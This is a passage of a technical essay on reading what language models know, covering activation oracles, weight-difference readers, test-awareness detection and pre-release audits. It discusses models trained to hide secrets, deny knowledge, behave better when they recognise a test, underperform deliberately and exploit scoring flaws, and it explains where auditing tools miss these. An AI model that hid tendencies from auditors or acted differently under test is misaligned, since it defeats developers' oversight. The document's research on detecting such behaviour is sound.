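The phrase "the stored fact" implies that a model stores each fact once, as a database does. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tested this assumption on OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, from many points in its training. The study used 105 of these checkpoints, 230 facts and six tasks, including completing a sentence, answering an open question, choosing from a list, and judging whether a statement is true.

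If all the tasks draw on one store, a fact that works for one task should work for the others as soon as the model can do them. Write E(f, t) for the checkpoint at which the model first reliably retrieves fact f on task t, E(f, other) for the earliest checkpoint at which it does so on any other task, and E(t) for the one at which it first manages at least a quarter of the facts on task t. A single store then predicts

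E(f, t) ≤ max(E(f, other), E(t)).

If the model can complete "The capital of France is" from checkpoint 20 and becomes competent at multiple choice at checkpoint 35, it should be able to pick Paris from a list by checkpoint 35. In 47.9% of the 1,031 testable pairs of fact and task, the model got the fact right on the task later than predicted or never. In a 32-billion-parameter version, the share was 50.3%.

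A quarter of the facts is a low bar for competence, so some of these delays may mean only that the model was still learning the task. Other results from the paper are harder to explain this way. In the fully trained model, 23% of the variation in performance came from particular combinations of fact and task, so adding the difficulty of the fact to the difficulty of the task would not fully predict how well the model did.

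Elhelo and colleagues also searched four other models for small sets of components that matter for one fact on one task. In OLMo-2-7B, removing such a set for a country's official language lowered accuracy on the chosen task by 29–89%, but changed accuracy by at most 8% for the same fact on other tasks or for other facts on the same task. The search was designed to find separate sets, so it can't show that nothing is shared. A set might also just connect a shared store of the fact to one kind of answer. Still, the results show that a model can lose a fact for one task and keep it for another.

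It is therefore safer to say that a model can retrieve a fact for a given task than that it has the fact. An overseer's question may be a different task from the one the fact was learned for, but the results on transfer between tasks are somewhat encouraging. Facts that had emerged on a task where the model produces the answer were also available for judging statements in 76–94% of cases. Facts that had emerged on a task where the model only picks an answer carried over to the other tasks, excluding judging statements, in only 3–42% of cases. Forecasting footage is more like producing an answer than picking one, so a danger the predictor learned from footage may be fairly easy to reach with a yes-or-no question, though nobody has tested this on a video model.

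### The reversal curse

GPT-4's trouble with Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is an example of the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B. Berglund and colleagues demonstrated this by training GPT-3 on invented facts, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Given a description like this, the model produced the right name 96.7% of the time, but given the name, it produced the right description only 0.1% of the time. When the training sentences put the name first, a model given the description was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one. GPT-4 could name a real celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the names of those parents, it could identify the child only 33% of the time.

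*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) sets out the usual explanation, which is that a model that reads from left to right learns from "A is B" to predict B after A, but the sentence doesn't train it to predict A after B.

The gap is much smaller in recent models, but it remains. Calderon and colleagues measured GPT-5's recall of facts it had stored at 82.9% in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Letting the model reason first cut the gap from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models associate the two names in both directions and that the errors are failures of recall.

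That doesn't quite follow. If "Tom Cruise" is among the options, the model can start from his name, recall his mother and match her to the question, using the fact in its original direction. The narrower gap in GPT-5 may also reflect training text that states more facts in both directions.

Training can also close the gap. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models on reversed text as well as normal text. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changed the training data and raised a small model's score on reversed questions from near zero to 50%. However, a model that answers better in both directions may still store them as separate entries. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found signs of this in models whose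 training objectives reduce the reversal curse.

### Did the predictor know of the danger?

Suppose the vault's predictor learned from a technical manual that pattern X corrupts the camera, but doesn't recall this when it processes a plan with X. Its activations represent the plan as ordinary, with a 2.1% chance of losing the diamond. A direct translator accurately reports this estimate, which is below the owners' limit of 4.8%, so they approve the plan. The real risk is 45.1%. With the same payoffs as before, the owners expect to gain 0.56, but their true expected loss is 8.47.

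Training may do little to prevent this. In the four-variable example, the chance that the camera will show the diamond is 98.98% for a plan with X and 98.00% for an ordinary plan, because successful tampering looks like a quiet night. A predictor that forgot about X would lose only about 0.004 bits per plan when forecasting this. Real footage has more detail, so training on it might penalize forgetting more, but the better the tampering, the less training rewards the model for remembering it.

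The predictor arguably knew. A guard who had read the manual but approved the plan without thinking of it could hardly claim ignorance afterwards. Philosophers would say the guard had a dispositional belief that didn't become occurrent. Asking "What does pattern X do?" would have drawn the answer from the guard or the predictor without teaching either of them anything.

The argument against starts with the owners' question, which was about this plan. The fact about X played no part in the forecast, so it fails the case criterion that Christiano and colleagues propose. It may also have left no trace in the activations. A reporter that answered 2.1% would not be hiding anything. If producing a fact in response to any prompt counted as knowing it, a model would know facts that it can produce only when given the paragraph it learned them from.

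I think the most useful answer is that the predictor knew that X corrupts cameras but didn't know that this plan was dangerous. Only the second piece of knowledge could have stopped the approval. The first still matters to the owners, because they may be able to fix the problem with a question instead of new training data. It also means solving ELK for activations would not be enough for them, since they would get an honest report of a judgment the predictor reached without using all it had learned.

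### Questions that trigger recall

If the predictor can read and write text, the owners could ask it about each feature of a plan, for example, "What happens when a program accesses the same memory location again and again?" They don't need to know about the danger to ask this, since they can see in the plan which features to ask about. They could then add the answer to the predictor's input and run the forecast again. A jump from 2.1% to 45.1% would show that the first forecast had left something out.

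The evidence on recall suggests that the owners should start some questions from the pattern and others from the camera, because the fact may be available in only one direction. They should also use several formats, ask both open questions and questions with candidate answers, and let the model reason in writing before it answers. Elhelo and colleagues found that the components a model uses to recall a fact on one task matter more for other tasks when the model reasons in writing, which suggests that reasoning gives it access to several stored versions of the fact.

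Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied why writing out reasoning helps a model answer even simple factual questions. Part of the benefit comes from extra computation. When they replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on one set of questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. The rest of the benefit comes from related facts that the model writes down before answering. Giving the model a short list of these facts, without stating the answer, recovered most of the benefit with reasoning switched off.

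This also carries a risk, because reasoning that contained invented facts led to wrong answers more often. A predictor asked about dangers might make one up. The owners could check its claims against other sources, or ask the same questions about patterns they know to be harmless and see how often it reports a danger.

The vault's owners could also measure how often the predictor fails to use what it has learned. Kazemnejad and colleagues (2023) first extracted facts from a model and then built tasks that depend on those facts, so that a failure would show that the model wasn't using them. The owners could do the same with plans whose dangers the predictor can describe when asked.

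Even so, a model's failure to mention a fact would not be reassuring. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that, by default, reasoning models don't reason as well as they could when recalling facts, although further training can improve this. In experiments by Calderon and colleagues, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that reasoning models had failed to recall directly. Even with reasoning, the strongest models missed 11–12% of all the facts, although the researchers already knew what to ask.

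## Knowledge trained in by fine-tuning: readers of activations and readers of weights

Nobody knows exactly what a large model learned from its original training text, so it is hard to check a tool meant to read the model's knowledge. Fine-tuning allows a cleaner test. Researchers use it to give a model a secret or an unusual tendency, then check whether the reader can discover it.

Write θ₀ for the weights of the original model, usually called the base model, and θ = θ₀ + τ for those of the fine-tuned one. Whatever fine-tuning taught the model is in τ. Many such experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes

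Wx + BAx.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, A has 16 rows and B has 16 columns, and together they have 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. Such an adapter takes few resources to train and is easy to attach or remove. Researchers use adapters to train secrets into models and to build the readers meant to detect them.

### Questions about activations

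An activation oracle is a copy of a model with an adapter that enables it to answer questions about the original's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles for three models with public weights and for Claude Haiku 3.5. With the public models, a researcher first runs the target model on some prompt and saves its activations v₁ to v_K from one layer. The oracle's own prompt contains the layer number, K placeholder tokens and a question in plain English. After the oracle's second layer, its activation hᵢ at each placeholder changes to

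hᵢ′ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖,

where the bars stand for the length of a vector. From then on, the oracle processes the saved activations as if they were part of its input text. The formula rescales each saved vector to the length of hᵢ, so the oracle receives its direction but not its size.

The training set has about a million examples. In 600,000 of them, the oracle predicts the text just before or after the place where the activations came from. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions from seven datasets, such as whether a review is positive, and the remaining 64,000 concern instructions that the target model received at the start of a conversation. The researchers have the text, so they can supply the right answers without interpreting any activations. For a model with 8 billion parameters, training takes about ten hours on one high-end graphics processor.

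All the oracle's training activations come from the base model, but the tests use fine-tuned versions that it has never seen. In two of the tests, the secret is in the weights. For one, twenty models learned to give hints about a word, as in the game Taboo, without ever saying it. For the other, models learned to tailor their answers to a man or a woman while denying that they knew the user's gender. In a third test, the secret is in the context. The model receives an encoded instruction with each request and has learned to follow it without revealing it.

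The oracle named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. It recovered the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%, and it also did better on gender. These figures come from different models and tasks, so they don't show that secrets in the context are easier to read than secrets in the weights. A much simpler method beat the oracle on one of the three tests by making the model continue a text beginning "The secret is".

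Karvonen and colleagues tested knowledge in the weights more directly by fine-tuning models on invented biographies of 100 people. The prompt contained only "My name is" and one of the names, so an oracle could not succeed by reconstructing the prompt. When asked for details such as the person's favourite food or sport, the oracles for the public models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for the same models without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time.

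The fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people. Part of the gap may come from recall, since a name alone might not bring every stored fact into the activations. The models' knowledge also depended on the form of the question, and their accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers asked about the same facts in yes-or-no form. The oracles made mistakes too, often guessing when they should have said they couldn't tell, because their training didn't teach them to express uncertainty.

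### A shift that appears in unrelated text

An oracle reads activations from a prompt that someone has chosen, and a bad choice may leave the secret out. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, avoid having to choose. They run the base model and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 ordinary texts and average the difference in their activations at token j:

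δⱼ = (1/N) Σₓ [hⱼ(x; θ) − hⱼ(x; θ₀)].

They do this for the first five tokens, at the middle layer. Averaging removes most of what depends on the particular text. Suppose fine-tuning has moved the activations by 0.1 in some direction on every text, while the rest of the difference varies from text to text with a standard deviation of 1. A single text would not reveal the shift, but averaging over 10,000 texts reduces the error to 1/√10,000 = 0.01, a tenth of the shift.

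Minder and colleagues turn δ into words in two ways. They insert it into a prompt that makes the model name what a vector represents, and they add it to the model's activations while the model writes. One model had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. The first method produced the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" from its δ. When they added δ while the model wrote a joke about a barista, the joke included a cat.

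To measure how much this reveals, they gave the results to an AI agent that could also send up to five prompts to both models. The agent identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. A second agent, which didn't have the results, did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The first agent gave a detailed and mostly correct account for 30% of the models, and the second for 1%.

The shift seems to be a form of overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. When Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the base model's, predictions of the fine-tuning texts got worse, and in two of three models, predictions of ordinary text got better.

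The method therefore depends on how narrow the training was. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training texts weakened the shift considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agents' average grades no longer rose above the level for naming the subject. The broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

Karvonen and colleagues trained six models on such a mixture to give bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, with ordinary chat as half the data. They gave their oracle the activation differences instead of ordinary activations. An agent given the oracle's answers scored about 2 out of 5, as did an agent using Minder and colleagues' tools. A score of 2 means that the agent named the subject but didn't notice that the advice was bad. Only one of the six models gave misaligned answers on other subjects to any significant extent, so a higher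 score may not have been possible.

A tendency that appears only on rare inputs is even harder to find. If fine-tuning changes the activations by d on a fraction p of texts and leaves the rest unchanged, the average shift is p·d. If the input occurs once in a million texts, a sample of 10,000 texts has a 99% chance of containing no examples.

### Getting a model to describe its own weight change

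Both methods start from activations on some text. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train a model to report on τ itself. They first make many fine-tuned versions of one base model, each with a change τᵢ that they can describe in words, yᵢ. They then train a single adapter A that works on all of them, by minimising

−(1/n) Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | q; θ₀ + τᵢ + A),

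where q is a question such as "What topic were you trained on?" With the adapter attached, each altered model should answer with its own description. The hope is that an altered model outside the training set will do the same.

In the first experiment, each of 4,760 versions brought up a particular topic only if a message began with a secret three-digit code. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 versions and tested it on the remaining 100, without giving the code. With the adapter, answers from Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, scored 4.76 out of 5 for closeness to the true topic, compared with 1.21 without it. In the second experiment, each version had learned 100 news stories written from the same headline, and the adapter's attempts at the headline scored 4.22. But an adapter trained on topics scored only 1.25 on headlines, so it had learned to report little beyond the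 kind of change it was trained on.

The results also depended on what Goel and colleagues asked about the change. When they trained adapters to report the secret codes instead of the topics, the adapters got none of 100 right for any of the five models tested.

A simplified case suggests why. In the first experiment each τ had rank 1, so in any one layer it adds

b (a·x)

to the output, where a and b are vectors. The vector a determines which inputs the change responds to, and b determines what it contributes when it responds. If the adapter alters x enough to make a·x large, b appears in the activations, and later layers can put it into words. The vector a never appears there, only the single number a·x. Working out a from such numbers would take 4,096 independent inputs in a layer of that width. Real fine-tuning changes many layers at once, but the same asymmetry may hold.

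Goel and colleagues compare the task with reading a program that prints "yes" if its input has a particular cryptographic hash and "no" otherwise. Anyone can see from the code what the program might print, but finding an input that makes it print "yes" is practically impossible.

This also shows that "reader of weights" is a loose description. The adapter is attached to the altered model and doesn't take the numbers in τ as input, so τ affects the answer only through the activations that arise while the model answers. Goel and colleagues leave open whether the adapter works mostly on weights or on activations. Its advantage over an oracle is that it can bring out the change without needing a prompt that happens to do so.

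*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addressed the narrowness by training on a wider variety of changes. Its main adapter was trained on about 600 versions of Llama 3.3 70B in six categories, including harmless quirks, harmful roles and behaviour that depends on a trigger. A second stage trained the adapter to give accurate reports rather than invented ones. Using larger models helped most. In tests on one family of models, with only the first stage of training, the share of correct reports rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion.

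The three kinds of reader compare as follows:

| | Activation oracle | Activation differences | Adapter that describes weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Input** | Activations from a chosen prompt | Average difference between two models on ordinary text | A question put to the fine-tuned model, with the adapter attached |
| **Training** | About a million questions about the base model's activations | None, apart from adjusting the strength of δ | Hundreds or thousands of fine-tuned models with known changes |
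| **Questions it can answer** | Any question in words | What the fine-tuning was about | What behaviour or knowledge the fine-tuning added |
| **Blind spots** | Facts that the prompt doesn't call up | Broad or mixed training, and behaviour on rare inputs | Triggers, and changes unlike those in its training |

### An oracle that learns to ignore the secret

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that training an oracle on the model it will inspect can make it worse at the task that matters most. Such training might be expected to help, since it gets the oracle used to that model's activations. They trained 20 versions of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo, each with one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and then trained an oracle on the activations of each version. Every oracle was trained on the same questions, so only the model supplying the activations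 differed.

The effect was clearest for models trained only to give helpful hints. An oracle trained on the base model named their secret word in 94% of cases, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret. Counting close associations as correct raised these figures to 99%, 86% and 51%. The "leaf" oracle could still read "moon" from a model that was hiding both words. All the oracles did worse on models that had learned to refuse questions about the secret, and the differences between oracles were smaller.

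Linear probes on an oracle's own late activations could still identify the word, so the information had not been lost. But the oracle ranked that word low when answering, and often gave another word high probability. Removing the oracle's adapter from layers 18 to 23 did more to restore the right word than removing it from any other layers.

Bersia and Gaintseva don't establish why training has this effect, but a plausible explanation is that the activations of the "leaf" model carry some trace of "leaf" whatever the question is about. The trace never helps the oracle choose between answers in training, and an oracle that mentioned leaves would usually be wrong. Training therefore rewards the oracle for leaving out whatever is always present, including the secret in a model that has a lasting one.

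If that is right, an oracle trained on a base model might also fail to report that model's lasting tendencies. The Taboo experiments don't test this, because fine-tuning added every secret later. They cover one base model and five words, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown. Even so, an auditor should be wary of relying on an oracle trained only on activations from the model being audited.

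### Whether the model thinks it is being tested

Unlike a Taboo word, which is the same in every conversation, a model's belief that someone is testing it may be present in one conversation and absent from the next. This belief matters because developers rely partly on tests to decide whether to release a model, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, which is where researchers usually look for signs of recognition. The UK AI Security Institute asked two versions of Claude Opus, after an interaction, whether it had been a test. Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested without prompting 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

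Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) report those figures in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. To study the problem, they trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it classifies a prompt as a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. Whether the sign appears gives each prompt a label, which researchers can try to predict with readers of activations. When the instructions said that the conversation was not a test, the sign appeared in fewer than 1% of answers on each of the 14 datasets compared.

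The label is imperfect because the sign mainly shows that the model has recognised an exam question, and misses cases where the model suspects what a request is for. The sign appeared in 99.7% of answers on a multiple-choice exam but in only 5.0% of answers to a set of harmful requests, although the original model remarked on the purpose of those requests fairly often.

Donnelly and colleagues trained an oracle on the original model and asked it whether the new model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment". Across four datasets, the oracle's median AUROC was 0.632, where 0.5 is chance. The best linear probe reached 0.661 and the best version of the Jacobian lens 0.717. These figures overstate performance because each is the best of several versions. The best results came from activations just before the model began to reason. It may not yet have formed a belief about whether it was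 being tested at that point, but later activations mostly gave no better results.

One reason this is harder than finding a lasting secret is that nobody can average over conversations. Suppose that a reader's scores follow bell curves of equal width for models with and without some property, and that its errors on different prompts are independent. Averaging the scores from n prompts then raises the AUROC to

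Φ(√n · Φ⁻¹(AUROC for one prompt)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. With 25 prompts, an AUROC of 0.632 becomes Φ(5 × 0.337) ≈ 0.95. A weak reader could therefore be quite good at detecting a property that stays the same. The belief that this prompt is a test can differ from prompt to prompt, so there is only one case to read. Averaging over the tokens of one conversation would help less, because errors within a conversation tend to go together.

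### Approving an action and approving a model

The owners of the SmartVault had a particular plan in front of them, and a good answer about that plan was enough. A developer who releases a model is approving its behaviour on inputs that users have not written yet. If H(x, θ) is the expected harm when a model with weights θ receives input x, the vault's owners need H for one x. The developer needs something like

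Σₓ P(x) H(x, θ),

where P(x) is how often each input will occur, and perhaps also the worst case over all the inputs that a hostile user could find.

Tests cover only a sample of these inputs. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) uses a suite of 1,523 safety prompts. A model that fails on 0.2% of such prompts would still have about a 5% chance of passing the whole suite, since (1 − 0.002)^1523 ≈ 5%, and it would fail about 20,000 times in ten million similar conversations. This calculation assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the suite contains, but hostile users will try to send different ones.

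It also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Suppose a model never misbehaves in conversations it classifies as tests, and misbehaves in 5% of all others. If it classifies 90% of tests correctly, its failure rate in tests will be 0.5%. If it classifies only 10% of ordinary conversations as tests, its failure rate in use will be 4.5%, nine times higher.

A reader of activations could correct for this only if it were accurate enough to find the tests that the model didn't recognise. If we used a reader with an AUROC of 0.632 to select the tenth of tests that look least recognised, only about 19% of those tests would really be unrecognised, under the bell-curve assumption. The failure rate across the selected tests would be about 1%, still far below 4.5%.

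The model's belief that "this is a test" is about one case, and a good enough reader could find it in the activations. Its tendency to behave well in tests is general, and the model has it even when nobody is testing it. A developer deciding whether to release the model wants to know about this tendency. Reading the belief in each test gives only indirect evidence of the tendency, by showing how behaviour changes when the belief does.

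### What the weights can reveal before release

The weights seem the natural place to look for such a tendency because, apart from random sampling, they determine how the model will behave even on inputs nobody has thought of. But they don't contain P(x), which depends on the users. And as the hash example shows, even complete access to the weights may not be enough to find the inputs that cause harm.

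Existing readers do part of what a developer needs. Shenoy and colleagues tested their reader, an adapter, on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden tendencies that had been trained not to disclose them. An AI agent that could use the adapter identified the tendency 59% of the time, compared with 53% using the next-best tool and 44% using the best earlier tool that examines the model's internals. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right. Since all 56 models had a hidden tendency, these results don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

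The adapter sometimes makes false reports. Shenoy and colleagues also examined two models that deliberately underperform on certain tasks. The adapter mentioned deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of its responses about these two models, but also in 15.8% of its responses about models with other problems.

A report of a dangerous tendency could be enough to stop a release once other tests had confirmed it. The developer wouldn't need to know the trigger, just as the vault's owners could reject a plan without understanding transistors. A clean report is worth much less. Suppose that one in ten fine-tuned models has a hidden problem, and that an audit finds 59% of the problems and never raises a false alarm. After a clean report, the chance of a problem is

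0.1 × 0.41 / (0.1 × 0.41 + 0.9) ≈ 4.4%.

So the audit roughly halves the risk. The original decision might still look reasonable for a minor product, but it would be hard to justify for a model that could do serious damage.

The reports also tend to omit when a tendency appears and why. Nine of the models in Shenoy and colleagues' tests had learned to comply with harmful requests when the requests were encoded. For seven of them, at least one audit found that the model no longer refused harmful requests, but the adapter never mentioned the encoding. Another model had learned dozens of habits that exploit flaws in the scoring system used for training. The adapter reported 16 of 52 such habits, while the model reported 2 unaided. The adapter never reported their shared aim, which was to get a high score. A developer who knew that aim could predict new habits, including ones that appear only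 in untested situations.

Describing a model by how it differs from its base can also miss tendencies the base already had. Shenoy and colleagues trained new adapters using two models with hidden tendencies as the starting points. The adapters reported the existing tendency in 8% and 10% of responses. The rates were 22% and 26% when fine-tuning introduced the same tendencies after the adapter was trained. A customer who fine-tunes a well-tested model may care mainly about the change, but the company that trained the original has no earlier, trusted version to compare it with, so it needs a description of everything the weights contain.

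In ordinary use, harmful changes may also come about by accident. Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, and then no developer has a description of the change to train a reader on. Yoshida and colleagues therefore measured the side effects in 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published. A language model scored each answer to a safety prompt from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance, and the change in category c was

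Δe_c = e_c(θ) − e_c(θ₀),

where e_c is the average score in that category. They trained readers to describe these changes in words. One design processes the base weights' output Wx and the adapter's output BAx separately, so that the reader can distinguish what fine-tuning contributed. It generally did better than the ordinary design, and the readers also worked to some extent on new models and on categories of harm that they had not trained on.

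This is closer to what a developer needs, because the answer concerns a whole category of inputs. But the labels come from the same kind of tests that the reader is supposed to supplement. If a model behaves well on every test prompt but badly on an input outside the tests, the training label will be wrong, and a reader that reproduces it perfectly will be wrong too. Yoshida and colleagues propose such self-reports as a lightweight first check before full testing. A developer could use them to choose which categories to test most thoroughly, but would still have to search for the harmful inputs.

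## One document, in the context or in the weights

A model can be given new information through fine-tuning or through text in its context. Suppose the vault's predictor reads text as well as video, and the owners have a maintenance manual. One rule in the manual is that a plan with memory pattern X leads to camera tampering about half the time. The owners could put the manual in the context before every plan, or train the predictor on it. The forecasts might be the same either way, but the rule would be in the context in the first case and in the weights in the second, and different devices could read it.

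### Where a reader would find the rule

A transformer's attention layers turn each token i of the manual into a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and the model stores both for later use. When it reaches the plan, each token there forms a vector q, and the attention layer collects

Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

and d is the length of the key vectors. Suppose that the manual contains only two items, the warning about X and a note about door hinges. If a token that mentions X scores 4 against the warning and 0 against the note, the warning gets 98% of the attention. For a token about hinges the scores might be the other way round, and the warning would get 2%.

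The model computes the manual's keys and values before it reaches the plan, so they are the same for every plan that follows. They hold general knowledge in the form of activations, and they last until someone clears the context. A reader of activations could find the warning there even if the predictor doesn't use it on a plan that contains X. It would have to read the activations at the manual's tokens, because those at the plan's tokens might show no trace of the warning. A reader of weights would find nothing, because putting the manual in the context doesn't change the weights.

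If the owners train the predictor on the manual instead, the change in the weights is present on every input, but the activations need not contain the rule unless something in the input causes the predictor to retrieve it. A reader of weight changes might identify the manual's subject, but Goel and colleagues' adapters were much better at reporting what a change contributes than what triggers it. A reader with the same weakness might report that something attacks the camera and leave out pattern X.

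The owners also lose a much simpler option. While the manual is in the context, they can read it themselves.

### Context as a change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that context has the same effect on a transformer's output as a certain change to its weights. In a transformer block, attention comes first, and a feed-forward layer then multiplies the result by a weight matrix W. Without the manual, attention produces some vector A for the token that the model is processing. With the manual it produces A + ΔA. We want a change ΔW that makes the layer do without the manual what it originally did with it:

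(W + ΔW)A = W(A + ΔA).

Subtracting WA from both sides leaves ΔW A = WΔA. Since AᵀA = ‖A‖², one solution, for any A other than zero, is

ΔW = (WΔA)Aᵀ / ‖A‖².

For example, let W = diag(1, 3), A = (1, 0) and ΔA = (0, 2). With the manual, the layer computes W(1, 2) = (1, 6). For the patch, WΔA = (0, 6), so ΔW has a 6 in its lower left corner and zeros elsewhere. The rows of W + ΔW are (1, 0) and (6, 3), and multiplying this matrix by A also gives (1, 6).

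ΔW is a column times a row, so it has rank 1, like the smallest LoRA adapter. Of all the matrices that solve the equation, it has the smallest sum of squared entries. Real blocks also pass A around the feed-forward layer, so they need a second patch to the layer's output, for instance to its output bias.

Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extended the result to current language model designs, such as those of Gemma and Llama. They removed the prompt from Gemma 3 1B and applied a new patch to its weights for each token. At 32-bit precision, the patched model produced exactly the same text as the original model with the prompt.

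### A new patch for every token

The formula for ΔW contains A, which comes from the token the model is processing (the query). *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) shows that each position in a text has its own update. Suppose another query has A = (0, 1), and the manual again adds (0, 2). The correct output is W(0, 3) = (0, 9). The patch from the first query gives (0, 3), which is what the layer would compute without the manual. In general, a patch has no effect on inputs at right angles to the one it came from.

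A different patch, with (0, 0) and (6, 6) as its rows, gives the right output for both queries. But for a third query with A = (1, 1) and the same ΔA, it gives (1, 15) instead of (1, 9). No single matrix works for all three. Adding a constant vector would solve this example because ΔA is always the same, but in a real model ΔA also varies with the query. Dherin and colleagues conclude that, in general, one fixed weight update can't reproduce a context exactly.

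The identity therefore doesn't turn the manual into lasting general knowledge. Each ΔW concerns one query, and anyone who knows W, A and ΔA can calculate it, so a reader learns nothing from it that isn't already in the activations. Someone also has to run the model with the manual to find ΔA.

We also can't learn much from the identity about what the model learned in training, because it holds for any text, even gibberish, and for any weights, even the random ones a network has before training. Dherin and colleagues also write the successive patches as steps of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that any sequence of additive updates can be written this way. They have some separate evidence for the comparison with learning. In a transformer trained on linear regression, the patches from a set of examples pointed in much the same direction as the weight changes from fine-tuning on those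 examples. Linear regression is a very simple task, though, and Goldwaser and colleagues warn that the equivalence doesn't imply that a transformer carries out such a learning algorithm when it reads.

### One patch for all queries

A lasting version of the manual has to be an approximation. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, take a set of example queries and look for the single matrix M that minimises

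Σᵢ ‖M Aᵢ − WΔAᵢ‖².

For the three queries above, the best M has (0, 0) and (4, 4) as its rows. It gives (1, 4), (0, 7) and (1, 11), where the correct outputs are (1, 6), (0, 9) and (1, 9), so it is wrong by 2 each time. The full method also uses the average of the ΔAᵢ as a constant shift and works through the model one layer at a time. Mazzawi and colleagues tested it on Gemma 3 1B:

| What the context contained | Accuracy with the context | With the patch instead | With the patch and reworded questions |
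|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to add three numbers | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| Instruction to name a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% | not tested |
| Invented dictionary, 4 entries | 100% | 100% | 83.3% |
| Invented dictionary, 8 entries | 100% | 99% | 79.1% |
| Invented dictionary, 32 entries | 100% | 91% | 42.7% |

The capitals were already in the model's weights and the patch only had to convey the request, so the drop for capitals is not a loss of facts from the context. The dictionaries are more like the manual. The patch stored most of the 32 entries, but in a form that often worked only for questions worded like those used to make the patch. An owner who tested the patched predictor with the original questions would think it had absorbed the manual almost perfectly.

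### Trained caches and generated adapters

Another approach keeps the document in the form that attention uses. *Cartridges* (2025) describes how to train a small set of keys and values to replace those that the model would compute from the text. The model first writes questions and answers about each part of the document. Training then adjusts the cache, but not the model's weights, to minimise

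KL(P(answer | text, question) ‖ P(answer | cache, question)).

Both sides use the same model, one with the relevant text and the other with the cache. According to *Cartridges at Scale* (2026), the cache is 10 to 100 times shorter than the text, so a 100,000-token manual would need 1,000 to 10,000 positions. *Cartridges* reports that the model responds to a broad set of prompts as well with the cache as with the document. It also reports that a trained cache outperforms a LoRA adapter used for the same purpose, both on the kind of task used in training and on others.

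A trained cache has the shape of activations, but like weights, its numbers come from training and don't change with the input. A reader built for ordinary activations might work poorly on it, because its positions don't correspond to words. *Learned Structure in Cartridges* (2025), a preliminary study, describes the keys as routers that different caches can share. If that is right, a reader should find the manual's content mainly in the values.

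Training a cache for every document is slow, so several groups have built hypernetworks, which output the weights of other networks. In *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), the model reads the document once, and a hypernetwork turns the resulting activations at each layer into the two thin matrices of a LoRA adapter. *Doc-to-LoRA* processes long documents in chunks, and each chunk adds to the adapter's rank. *SHINE* (2026) trains its hypernetwork first on general language modelling, including reconstructing the document, and then on answering questions. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) instead trains the model with the adapter to match the same model with the document in its context. *Internalizer* (2026) shares most of its hypernetwork between different language models. *Latent Merger* (2026) reports that merging the hypernetwork's internal codes combines several documents more effectively than merging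 the finished adapters.

These systems really do turn activations into weights, unlike the identity, but one adapter has to serve every question about the document. What it keeps depends on the questions in its training. Suppose that the predictor puts the risk of tampering with X at 49% when it can read the manual, and at 0.1% when it has only the adapter. The divergence on that question is

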